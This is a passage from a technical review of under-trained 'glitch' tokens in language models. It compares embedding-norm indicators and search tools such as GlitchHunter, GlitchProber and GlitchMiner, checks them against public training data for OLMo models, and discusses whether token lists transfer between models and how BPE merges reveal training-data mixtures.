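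The 2 per cent cut-off is arbitrary, but the researchers checked it on OLMo by testing all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 (92 per cent) were among the 993 tokens in the top 2 per cent. The cut-off suits models like OLMo, in which fewer than a fifth of the candidates fail. In Qwen1.5-32B, 83 per cent of the candidates failed, so some tokens outside the cut-off would probably fail too, and the published count of 2,450 is best read as a minimum.

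The test can also be wrong in both directions. A model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign word every time it should copy it, and so fail on a word that was common in its training data. Nineteen copies of a string also make copying easy, so a token that passes may still cause errors in an ordinary question. Land and Bartolo say that in some cases the indicator predicts a token's effects better than the prompts do.

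### When the weights mislead

The norm of a token's input embedding depends on how the developer applied weight decay, which the documentation often leaves out. The first version of OLMo had no decay on its embeddings, so unused embeddings kept their starting length instead of falling to zero. Land and Bartolo therefore had to use the output embeddings for that model. Version 1.7 applies decay, and the norms of its untrained tokens are close to zero.

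GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related sets of open models, apply decay only to weights that the model uses in a given step. The rows of absent tokens are therefore the only ones that never decay, which is the opposite of the result derived above. The norms of absent tokens in these models are clearly above zero, but they are still lower than those of other tokens because the starting values were small, so the ranking remains useful. A researcher who defined untrained tokens as those with norms near zero would find none in these models. Land and Bartolo suggest that the treatment of decay could also change how well a model learns rare tokens and how badly it handles them, though they know of no systematic tests on recent models.

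Tokens added to the vocabulary late need to be compared separately, because a single threshold for the whole vocabulary would confuse late addition with rarity in the training data. Rakuten 7B is a Japanese model built by extending the vocabulary of a Mistral model and continuing its training. Its added tokens form their own cluster when plotted by the two indicators, presumably because they had different starting values and fewer training steps. One of these tokens, a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University that lacks the first character, is under-trained.

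The two indicators give conflicting results for control tokens. A control token that appears only as input has a well-trained input embedding, but its output embedding drifts like that of a token absent from training. In this case, the input norm correctly indicates that the token occurred in training. In a model with tied embeddings, the input and output effects both act on the same row, which makes the result harder to interpret.

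For tied models, a researcher also has to choose reference tokens by hand. Some vocabularies contain no impossible bytes, and some placeholders did occur in training. If trained tokens get into the reference set, the average of its embeddings points in the wrong direction and the whole ranking becomes less accurate. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the reference embeddings are similar to one another, as the embeddings of tokens absent from training should be.

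All the models tested this way so far use byte-pair encoding. Unigram, another method of building vocabularies, produces no intermediate fragments, and Land and Bartolo caution that results for it could be quite different.

### Searching for failures directly

Other researchers have built search tools that need different kinds of access. These tools search for tokens that a model mishandles for any reason, so their results are hard to compare with the counts above.

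Glitch tokens tend to lie close together among the input embeddings, and Li and colleagues built a tool, GlitchHunter, that uses this to find them. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer pairs. The Leiden algorithm, which finds communities in networks, then divides the tokens into clusters. GlitchHunter tests 5 per cent of the tokens in each cluster by prompting and discards any cluster whose sample contains no glitch token. It repeats the process with the remaining tokens until it discards no more clusters. This takes about a quarter of the text needed to test the whole vocabulary.

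Li and colleagues report that, across eight models, 99 per cent of the tokens their method returned were glitch tokens (the precision) and that it found 63 per cent of all glitch tokens (the recall). For comparison, they grouped the embeddings by k-means and took the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, which is close to the clue that led to the first discoveries. This baseline had a precision of only 30 per cent and a recall of 24 per cent.

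*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) records how strongly a model attends to each part of the prompt as it processes a token, along with the values in its multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. In Llama 2, the difference between glitch tokens and normal ones grows in the later layers. The tool labels a random tenth of the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat each token. It compresses the recorded values to 75 numbers per token, trains a simple classifier on the labelled sample and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. It then uses the same repetition prompt to check every token the classifier flags.

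The final check guarantees the reported precision of 100 per cent, since a token that passes the repetition test is not a glitch token by the paper's definition. The recall of 64 per cent is more informative. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 0.78 in the main comparison, although the abstract gives 0.86. Without the final check it drops to about 0.52, so the internal values alone separate glitch tokens from other tokens only moderately well.

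Zhang and colleagues also ran GlitchHunter on their five models and measured a recall of 27 per cent, less than half of what its developers had reported. Most of the apparent drop comes from a higher count of the total number of glitch tokens. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which both teams tested, the developers' figures imply a total of about 2,300, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary. GlitchHunter found more glitch tokens in the rerun, 1,955 compared with about 1,494. In the base version of the same model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens among 639 candidates.

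Some definitions include spelling and counting letters, but this explains only part of such gaps. When Tang and colleagues counted only failures to repeat a token, their total for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 22,026 to 11,733, still 21 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. The scoring may explain part of the rest, because under an exact-match rule a token with a probability of 40 per cent fails if another token is more likely.

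GlitchMiner needs the most access, because it calculates gradients through the whole model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, ask the model to repeat a token and measure how undecided it is about what to write. Their measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v),

which is zero when the model is certain and large when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Computing this for every token would be slow, so the tool estimates it. It begins with one token t₀, takes its 32 nearest neighbours and approximates their entropy from the gradient ∇H at t₀:

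H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H·(eₜ − eₜ₀),

where e stands for a token's embedding. The approximation holds only over short distances, which is why the search stays among neighbours. The tool tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. To count as a glitch token, a candidate must also fail two further repetition prompts, adapted from the two earlier methods.

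| Method | Access it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's indicators | Embeddings to rank tokens; probabilities to confirm them | Top 2 per cent held 175 of 191 failures in OLMo v1.7 |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings; text responses | 99 per cent precision, 63 per cent recall on eight models; 27 per cent recall in a later rerun on five |
| GlitchProber | Values inside the layers; text responses | 100 per cent precision, 64 per cent recall on five models |
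| GlitchMiner | Gradients through the whole model | 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 tested, averaged over ten models |

All four methods need weights that the developer has released. Wu and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they gave three of the methods the same number of attempts and the same definition of failure. Among the first 1,000 tokens that each method picked, GlitchMiner found 612 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 554 and GlitchHunter found 41. The ranking did better than GlitchMiner in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it found 664 and GlitchMiner found 568, but GlitchMiner had overtaken it by the 2,000th token.

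A higher score in this comparison, however, doesn't necessarily make a method better for inferring what a model was trained on. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first 1,000 tokens that each method picked were all glitch tokens. GlitchMiner's largest advantages were in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, where it found 319 glitch tokens to the other method's 100, and in Mistral 7B, where it found 219 to 110. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 and 53 under-trained tokens in the base versions of those two models. When a model has few under-trained tokens, GlitchMiner's search for uncertainty may score higher by finding tokens that appeared often enough in training but that the model still copies badly. Those tokens raise GlitchMiner's score but aren't evidence of a gap in the training data.

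## Tests against training data that is public

Researchers judged the search methods above by whether a model mishandles the tokens they find. Checking whether those tokens were also rare in training requires counting them in the training corpus, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the data for its OLMo models. Its staff gave Land and Bartolo token counts and details of the weight decay, so they could check their indicators against the actual counts.

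### The full comparison on OLMo

The comparison covers OLMo v1.7, a model with 7 billion parameters and separate tables for input and output embeddings. For each token, Land and Bartolo had the indicators, its count in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data), and the highest probability the model assigned to it in prompts designed to make the model repeat it. Later passes over the same text would multiply every count by about the same factor, so counts from the first epoch are enough to rank the tokens by frequency.

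Each indicator rises with the token's count across ten orders of magnitude. The indicators were meant to pick out tokens that training had missed, but in OLMo they also separate moderately common tokens from very common ones. The paper shows this in scatter plots and gives no margin of error for a single token, so its evidence is better for ranking tokens by frequency than for estimating how often any one of them occurred.

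To show how the indicators relate to behaviour, the table splits the 49,575 tokens from the copying test by whether their input embedding norm was among the lowest 2 per cent.

| Norm of input embedding | Failed the copying test | Passed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2 per cent | 175 | 818 | 17.6 per cent |
| All others | 16 | 48,566 | 0.03 per cent |

A token in the lowest group was over 500 times as likely to fail as a token outside it. The paper reports 178 failures in that group for OLMo in its overview of all models, and between 175 and 179 in its comparison of formulas. This difference would raise the share of all failures found there from 92 to 94 per cent at most. Most of the 993 candidates passed, so a place in the lowest 2 per cent doesn't show that a model will mishandle a token, although every token with the very lowest values failed.

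The plots relate the indicators to the counts and to the prompt results, but they link the counts to the prompt results only indirectly. A token that fails was probably rare, because most failures have low indicators. This is less certain for the 16 failures in the second row. Some may lie just outside the cut-off, and others may be well-trained tokens that the model mishandles for another reason. For a model with open weights and secret data, a very low indicator is therefore better evidence of rarity than a failed prompt.

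### When one document produces a token

Counts from the training corpus show whether a token was rare, but finding out why it is in the vocabulary requires the corpus used to train the tokenizer. BigCode, the research collaboration behind StarCoder2, published that corpus, and Land and Bartolo searched it for the sources of under-trained tokens. The last column of the table gives a guess that an outsider could reasonably have made without the corpus.

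| Token | Source in the tokenizer corpus | Plausible wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| A 63-letter run of mock Latin beginning "ittrLoremipum" | One document showing how long a Java variable name can be | Placeholder text from many web pages |
| "BjKPZFq" | One document of base-64 strings, which encode binary data as letters and digits | A username |
| "Ostschwizertütsch" | One source file listing solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect | Text in Swiss German |

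The mock Latin contains some clues to its origin, unlike "BjKPZFq". The usual phrase is "Lorem ipsum", and Chizhov and colleagues point out that the misspelling "ipum" makes the token useless even for other projects that contain the phrase. The token begins with "ittr", the end of the repeated string, and continues with the string's beginning, so it must come from text that repeats the string without a break.

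A single source can also account for many tokens. Let R(t) be the number of code repositories that contain token t. If BPE makes t by joining a and b, then t can occur only where both parts occur, so

R(t) ≤ min(R(a), R(b)).

If a token occurs in only one repository, so does every longer token built from it. Chizhov and colleagues counted the repositories for each merge in their own code tokenizer and found whole families of tokens that came from a single repository. "FHI", "FHIR", "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" all come from one PHP project. FHIR is also a standard for exchanging health records, so an outsider might have taken the four tokens as evidence of a large amount of medical software. Even "chord", an ordinary English word, came from a single repository, guitartools.

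To infer that a developer used a whole website, a researcher therefore needs several tokens from the site that are unlikely to have come from the same page. The six r/counting usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary are better evidence than one username and its fragments would be, but all six could have come from the chart of the community's most active members.

### Traces of text processing

Text processing can leave traces across a whole class of tokens, as with the untrained tab in GPT-2. Tabs are common in source code and in text copied from tables, so leaving out a few websites could hardly have removed them all. A user who pastes text containing tabs probably gives the model a token it was never trained on.

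Land and Bartolo found a similar pattern in the Mistral models they tested, where most under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of token among the near-zero input embeddings of Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mistral model for code. Windows ends each line with a carriage return and a line feed, while most other systems use only the line feed. The under-trained tokens would result if the tokenizer corpus kept Windows line endings and the training text did not.

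Embeddings can also show that unwanted text remained in the data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines four recent open-weight models from Chinese developers who haven't disclosed their training data. Eight ASCII control characters never occur in the 540 megabytes of public text that the researchers used for comparison, but their embeddings look trained in three of the models. The researchers suggest that the training data contained binary files or wrongly encoded text.

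The placeholder for a masked word often looks trained because code and guides mention it. For that to happen, the tokenizer must have converted the spelled-out placeholder into the control token instead of splitting it up like other text. By contrast, 1,542 special tokens in AI21's Jamba appear untrained, and only the marker that opens a text appears trained.

The most specific trace is in the vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models, which contains several partial-character tokens from the emoji for the English flag. Unicode builds this emoji from a black flag followed by invisible "tag" characters. Land and Bartolo traced the tokens to an open-source program that extracts text from Wikipedia and converts small flag images into emojis. They submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released. The tokens indicate that the tokenizer corpus included Wikipedia text processed with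 this program. But both researchers worked at Cohere and may have known things about its data that an outsider wouldn't. Other companies could also have used the program, so the same tokens in another vocabulary would not show that its developer had copied Cohere's data.

### Later checks on other models

The OLMo comparison covers one model of moderate size, and the researchers knew how it handled weight decay. To test the effect of weight decay directly, Liu and colleagues trained four small models on text that excluded 500 vocabulary entries. They varied whether the input and output embeddings shared a table and whether decay applied to them. With separate tables and decay, the shrinkage of the unused input embeddings matched the prediction to five significant digits, leaving them at about 41 per cent of their starting norm after 3,000 steps. With a shared table or no decay, they stayed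 at a normal length.

The same researchers then examined OLMoE-1B-7B, another Ai2 model with public data. If the learning rate changes from step to step, the norm of an unused input embedding is

|x(T)| = |x(0)| Πₜ(1 − ηₜλ) ≈ |x(0)|e^(−λΣηₜ).

For OLMoE's published training schedule, λΣηₜ is between 26 and 27. The model has 251 input embeddings with norms below 10⁻⁶, and 250 of those norms are between 3.23×10⁻¹² and 3.50×10⁻¹², which implies that λΣηₜ is 26.3.

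The small differences between these 250 norms also suggest that their tokens never occurred in training, except perhaps very early. The length of a vector of d random starting values varies by a fraction of about 1/√(2d), which is 1.56 per cent for OLMoE. Decay multiplies every unused embedding by the same factor, so it should preserve this variation, and the measured figure is 1.59 per cent. When Liu and colleagues trained a different model on Telugu text, the first occurrence of a token moved its near-zero embedding by about 3.5×10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred million times the norms in OLMoE. Only an occurrence very early in training, while the embeddings were still long, could leave the variation intact. The remaining embedding has a norm of 6.5×10⁻⁷, which the paper doesn't explain. Its token may have occurred earlier in training and then never again.

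None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from OLMoE's corpus, and every token that did occur had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is weaker evidence of absence than the norms are. It is about one 14,000th of the model's 5.13 trillion training tokens, so a token that occurred 14,000 times at random in the training data would have a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The researchers also didn't prompt OLMoE to copy the tokens, so this test repeats only the comparison between weights and counts.

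A model without such short embeddings may still have untrained tokens. Liu and colleagues searched 291 sets of published weights for tokens that ordinary text can produce and whose input embeddings have norms below 10⁻⁶. They found some in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table. In the other 123 models with separate tables, the developers may not have applied weight decay to the embeddings, or training may have been too short. An embedding that starts with a norm of 0.9 falls below the threshold when λΣηₜ reaches about 14, which is roughly half of OLMoE's total.

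Several studies compare embeddings with frequency across the rest of the vocabulary. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) uses Pythia, whose training data is public, and estimates token frequencies from a sample of 14.3 billion tokens. At successive points in training, the study fits a linear formula,

−log fᵢ ≈ a + b·wᵢ,

where fᵢ is a token's frequency, wᵢ is its output embedding, and a and b are the same for all tokens. The output embeddings come to encode frequency early in training. This confirms on another model that the weights contain frequency information, but fitting the formula requires known frequencies, which an outsider lacks when the data is secret.

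Input embeddings may take longer than output embeddings to reflect token frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examines OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. With separate input and output embedding tables, the model's input norms were still clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0. Its output norms already rose with a token's frequency in a set of English text, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and then fell for the most common tokens.

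Zhang, Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in the input norms of three of their four models. They estimated token frequencies from public text in 33 languages and an assumed mixture of sources, then plotted norm against frequency. As a test, they used the norms to estimate how often the model had read the bytes that make up non-ASCII characters, and compared the result with the estimate from the public text.

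| Model | Token frequency at which the norm peaks | Typical error for non-ASCII bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | About 1 in 6,000 | 4 times too low |
| Qwen3.5-9B | About 1 in 180,000 | 50 times too low |
| MiniCPM5-2B | About 1 in 60,000 | 60 times too low |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | No peak visible | 11 per cent too low |

Because the developers haven't disclosed the real mixtures, these errors are estimates. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary but peak at different frequencies, so a curve fitted to one could mislead a researcher about the other. Tokens that never occurred were much easier to identify. In all four models, the only non-ASCII bytes that appeared untrained were the 13 that cannot occur in valid UTF-8. These results support using norms to find tokens that were absent from training, but not to estimate the frequency of common tokens in an uncalibrated model's training data.

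Chizhov and colleagues checked the indicators by testing whether low-ranked tokens are useful in new text. They removed tokens from their code tokenizer, starting with those that looked least trained, and measured how compactly it encoded code from GitHub repositories created after its training data ended. Removing the first 2,000 had no effect on compression. With the tokenizers they had built to favour widely used strings, compression began to worsen after only 100 removals, which suggests that the original result was not just because the new code was easy to encode.

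No published study appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on OLMo 2. That model would be a useful test because, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains, Ai2 trained it on open data but took its vocabulary from cl100k, OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test would also be harder, because Ai2 applied no weight decay to the embeddings, so a researcher would probably have to rely on the output indicators.

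The data for such a study is searchable. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output against all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training text. But a string search can count every "practitioner" as an occurrence of the fragment "practition", even where the tokenizer produces only the longer token. Token counts can also be off when the search index uses a different tokenizer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used Infini-gram, an index that mainly uses Llama 2's tokenizer. Some passages of 64 OLMo 2 tokens were only 46 tokens long in the index, so the study treats its frequencies as approximate. It gives none for OLMo 3 because the index had no API for that model's data. Exact token counts for either model would require running its own tokenizer over the whole corpus.

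## Whether a list of tokens found in one model holds for another

An outsider can't rank a closed model's tokens by their embeddings, so a common shortcut is to collect glitch tokens from an open model and try them on the closed one. The open-source program garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, automates this. It has a fixed list of potential glitch tokens, with a subset of 100 for quicker runs, and its developers expect that models with the same tokenizer probably can't repeat them. Land and Bartolo applied one procedure to several groups of models that share a vocabulary, so their counts can help test this expectation.

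### The same vocabulary with different data

Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each model, and the table gives the number they confirmed as under-trained.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed | Tested | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 | Web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 | Synthetic text and filtered web pages |
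| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 | 999 | The Pile |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX-20B | 10 | 993 | The Pile |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.9B | 14 | 993 | The Pile |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 | Ai2's public corpus |

EleutherAI, a research group, trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on The Pile, the same text it had used to build their tokenizer. The two models have almost the same number of confirmed tokens, although GPT-NeoX has about three times as many parameters, and both have far fewer than OLMo, which uses a vocabulary adapted from theirs. EleutherAI also trained GPT-J on The Pile, but with GPT-2's vocabulary, and GPT-J has 200 confirmed tokens compared with 10 for GPT-NeoX. The count therefore seems to depend mainly on how well the vocabulary fits the training data, though differences in how training treats the embeddings may also matter.

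The counts also limit how much of a list can carry over. Let A be the set of tokens confirmed in the first model and B the set confirmed in the second. Whatever the overlap between them,

|A ∩ B| / |A| ≤ min(|A|, |B|) / |A|.

The list from OLMo contains 178 tokens, but only 10 tokens are confirmed in GPT-NeoX, so at most 6 per cent of the list can hold there. The limit is 34 per cent for a list from GPT-J applied to GPT-2 XL. The actual overlap could be smaller, but a few tokens outside the tested 2 per cent might also fail, as 16 did in OLMo.

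Some tokens are more likely than others to be under-trained in more than one model. "FFIRMED", a fragment of "AFFIRMED", is under-trained in both GPT-NeoX and Pythia. Fragments like this are rare in almost any text. Tang and colleagues give a similar example from the recent Qwen3.8-27B, which mishandles "rastructure" but not "Infrastructure". The rarity of a username depends more on whether the developer's training data included the forum where it appears. Even so, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in both GPT-J and Phi-2, whose developers used very different data.

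Glitch tokens have also carried over to closed models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 has GPT-2's vocabulary, and Li and colleagues asked it about the game studio Nitrome. It answered correctly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they removed a space, so that "TheNitrome" became a single token, the model described curry dishes.

### GPT-4's vocabulary in other companies' models

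OpenAI uses the cl100k vocabulary for its closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alibaba extended it for Qwen, Meta extended it for Llama 3, and Stability AI made smaller changes for StableLM2. Land and Bartolo found that these open models share a number of under-trained tokens from the original vocabulary. One is " ForCanBeConverted", which appears to be part of a name from source code.

Many of the other tokens are new. In Qwen, they include the rare Korean characters that Alibaba added, and in Llama 3, they include a garbled run of Cyrillic letters among the roughly 28,000 entries that Meta added. These tokens can't be used to test GPT-4, because its tokenizer doesn't contain them and would split the same text into different tokens.

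Even a token in both vocabularies may be used differently by each model. StableLM2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so it never produces the tokens for two- and three-digit numbers that StableLM2 inherited from cl100k. GPT-4 uses those tokens all the time. Anyone applying one model's list to another therefore has to check that both vocabularies contain each token and that both tokenizers can produce it.

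A shared token such as " ForCanBeConverted" is a better candidate than one found in a single model, because it was rare in training data that three companies assembled separately. But the three results aren't fully independent, because the companies probably drew on similar web crawls and code repositories and may have removed similar material.

OpenAI's own models can also be expected to have fewer under-trained tokens than the models that borrowed its vocabulary, because OpenAI's training data probably had more in common with the text used to build the tokenizer. Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI took a vocabulary built from another company's text. GPT-NeoX and OLMo show how large this effect can be, but GPT-NeoX is an extreme case because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same corpus, which may not be true of OpenAI's. Still, a list compiled from models that borrowed the vocabulary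 is likely to include tokens that are well trained in OpenAI's models.

### The same family at different sizes

A list from a small model does not always hold for a larger one in the same family, so differences in data are probably not the only obstacle. The counts of tokens found in the small and large models agree in some families and differ by a factor of four in others.

| Models | Confirmed in smaller | Confirmed in larger | Tested in each | Largest share of the smaller model's list that can hold for the larger |
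|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 3,161 | 800 | 5,117 | 25 per cent |
| Command R and R+ | 306 | 75 | 5,012 | 25 per cent |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 556 | 462 | 2,540 | 83 per cent |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 20 | 32 | 639 | 100 per cent |
| GPT-2 Medium and XL | 49 | 67 | 999 | 100 per cent |

Few of these pairs isolate the effect of size. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 models on the same collection of web pages. Willison relays figures of 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, including the 8B model, in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. But Meta lists a knowledge cut-off of March 2023 for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for the 70B model, so their data differed at least in part despite the equal token counts. Google reported training Gemma 7B on at least twice as many tokens as Gemma 2B. Cohere hasn't disclosed the data for either Command R model.

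The two large differences are therefore in families where the amount of training data changed or is unknown. More training text and a greater ability to copy unfamiliar tokens could each explain part of the drop from Gemma 2B to Gemma 7B. But in GPT-2 and Llama 2, the larger model has more confirmed tokens, so size doesn't reliably reduce the number. Those counts are small, and a few tokens close to the 1 per cent probability threshold could account for much of the difference.

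The uncertainty is greater for a closed model than for any of these pairs, because outsiders usually don't know the model's size or how much text it was trained on.

### Why recent papers report many more glitch tokens

A token list also depends on the test that produced it. Land and Bartolo put the typical share of under-trained tokens at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary, though the share is 0.02 per cent in GPT-NeoX and 1.2 per cent in Gemma 2B. In *GlitchPatch*, by contrast, Tang and colleagues classify between 11.86 and 19.50 per cent of the vocabulary as glitch tokens in each of ten models.

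Their test, GlitchQuiz, comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the test as inspired by the way people learn language. The version in *GlitchPatch* uses repetition, spelling and counting tasks, and classifies a token as a glitch token if the model fails any one of them.

This rule produces high counts even if each task is fairly easy. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5 per cent of tokens in each task, and the mistakes are independent of one another. The share that fails at least one task is

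1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14.3 per cent,

while the share that fails all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same tokens, so the true gap between the two rules is smaller. But Land and Bartolo's rule is of the second kind, since a token must fail at all nine positions they check. They also test only 2 per cent of the eligible tokens, so their method could never produce a rate like those in *GlitchPatch*.

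GlitchQuiz also covers entries that the other method leaves out. It tests partial characters by using the readable part of the bytes, or by counting and spelling byte by byte. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5 per cent) are single bytes or other short units with no alternative tokenization. GlitchQuiz limits answers to 64 tokens, which probably makes the spelling task impossible for the longest entries, such as long runs of spaces.

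Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens in each model fail only the counting task. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80 to 88 per cent of each vocabulary passes this task, so the models can generally count characters and the failures are related to the particular tokens. But a token could fail because it is long or awkwardly spelled. Ordinary text seldom states how many letters even a common word has, so a counting failure is poor evidence that a token was rare in training.

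The gap remains when spelling is left out as well as counting. Judged on repetition alone, 6.8 to 9.6 per cent of the vocabulary still fails, depending on the model. The scoring requires every byte to match, so it counts as failures the small changes in spacing and punctuation that Land and Bartolo designed their prompts to tolerate.

The GlitchQuiz rates also vary much less than one would expect if they mainly reflected gaps in training data. The highest is only 1.6 times the lowest, while Land and Bartolo's rates range from 0.02 per cent in GPT-NeoX to 1.6 per cent in Qwen1.5-32B. The two studies used different models, but their results disagree even for closely related models. Mistral 7B version 0.2 has the highest GlitchQuiz rate of the ten, at 19.50 per cent, but Land and Bartolo confirmed only 53 tokens in version 0.3, or 0.16 per cent of its vocabulary. The GlitchQuiz rate for Llama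 3.1 8B is lower, at 17.17 per cent, while Land and Bartolo's rate for Llama 3 8B is higher, at 0.43 per cent, so the two methods rank the Mistral and Llama families in opposite order.

### How much depends on the model

Tang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models that share a vocabulary. Meta gives the same knowledge cut-off and the same approximate amount of training text for both. The study also includes figures for stricter definitions of a glitch token, which let us divide each model's glitch tokens by type of failure, both for these models and for two Gemma 4 models.

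| Model | Fails repetition | Repeats correctly but fails spelling | Fails only counting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 48,287 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 36,045 |

The larger Llama model has 6,148 fewer glitch tokens, and half of that reduction comes from tokens that fail only the counting task. Repetition failures fall by only 14 per cent. Similarly, in Gemma 4, counting-only failures fall by half and repetition failures by 7 per cent. If the two Llama models were trained on much the same text, most of the difference must come from how much each model could learn from it. Spelling and counting depend heavily on that ability, so a list based on all three tasks will transfer less well to a stronger model than a list based on repetition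 alone.

Three Qwen models with the same vocabulary provide similar evidence, though Alibaba hasn't disclosed their training data. Qwen3.6-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B have 31,040 and 29,451 glitch tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, has 35,261. The number of glitch tokens therefore differs more than twice as much between the two 3.6 designs as between the two generations of the 27B model.

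There is less evidence for closed models. Li and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in their survey and ran each experiment five times at temperature 0. But their total combines results from three vocabularies, so it doesn't show how closely those two models, which share a vocabulary, agree. The abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that the effects of glitch tokens carry over to commercial systems, but it doesn't name any or give counts. The team disclosed its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the disclosures don't show how many tokens each provider's model mishandles.

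The same abstract reports effects that carry over between tokenizers. A shared under-trained token cannot explain an error in the second model if that model's tokenizer splits the string into several common tokens, because the model then has no embedding for the original token.

### What a borrowed list is good for

A borrowed list can save a lot of searching even if most of it is wrong. Suppose OLMo's 178 tokens included only one of the ten confirmed for GPT-NeoX. Testing the list on GPT-NeoX would have a success rate of 0.56 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, which is 28 times as efficient. If the list included all ten, it would be about 280 times as efficient. This is a good reason to start with a borrowed list when a closed model charges for every query, as Land and Bartolo did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

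Which tokens stay on the list must then depend on the closed model's own responses. Tang and colleagues apply this rule to their repair method, which replaces glitch tokens with shorter ones. They test each model's vocabulary separately, even when models share a tokenizer, and say the replacement table must be rebuilt whenever the weights change, including after fine-tuning. In a related criticism, Wu and colleagues argue that search methods based on patterns fixed in advance adapt poorly to new architectures.

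The best source for such a list is an open model from the same company with the same tokenizer, as gpt-oss is for GPT-5, because the two may also share training data. If there is no such model, tokens that several independent models cannot repeat are better candidates than the much longer lists from spelling and counting tests. A list from a single model that reuses the vocabulary is mainly evidence about that model's training data.

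A borrowed list may also include strings that the closed model handles well. If the model gives facts about such a string that the prompt didn't supply, as text-davinci-003 did with " gmaxwell", its training text probably contained the string.

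## What a published vocabulary says about undisclosed data

Testing a closed model on borrowed glitch tokens requires queries, but researchers can study its published vocabulary without querying the model. An entry that BPE created was frequent in the tokenizer corpus, and its position in the merge list roughly indicates how frequent. Researchers have used this information to estimate the mix of languages and sources in a tokenizer corpus and the frequency of single phrases. They have also tried to determine whether the corpus included a particular website.

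### Working out the mixture from the merges

Hayase and colleagues start from the rule that BPE always merges the most frequent pair. Suppose the tokenizer corpus is a mixture of n categories of text with unknown shares α₁ to αₙ, which add up to 1. The researcher collects sample text for each category and applies the first t − 1 published merges to it. Let cᵢ(p, t) be the number of times pair p then occurs in a fixed amount of text from category i. If the next published merge is m, then

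Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t) for every other pair p.

The researcher can count everything in this inequality except the shares, so each competing pair puts a linear constraint on them.

In an invented example with two sources, English prose and program code, the constraints quickly narrow the range of possible values for α, the share of code. The counts are per 1,000 pairs of text, after the earlier merges.

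| Step | Published merge (count in English, in code) | Closest competitor (count in English, in code) | Constraint on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | space + space (2, 60) | space + t (25, 8) | at least 30.7 per cent |
| 2 | space + t (25, 6) | semicolon + line break (0, 30) | at most 51.0 per cent |
| 3 | semicolon + line break (0, 30) | i + n (20, 9) | at least 48.8 per cent |

In the first row, 60α + 2(1 − α) must be at least 8α + 25(1 − α), so α ≥ 23/75. After three merges, the share of code must lie between 48.8 and 51.0 per cent.

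With real data the constraints can contradict one another, because the samples are not the developer's own text. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that make them as small as possible. They add a non-negative variable v for each merge and another for each pair:

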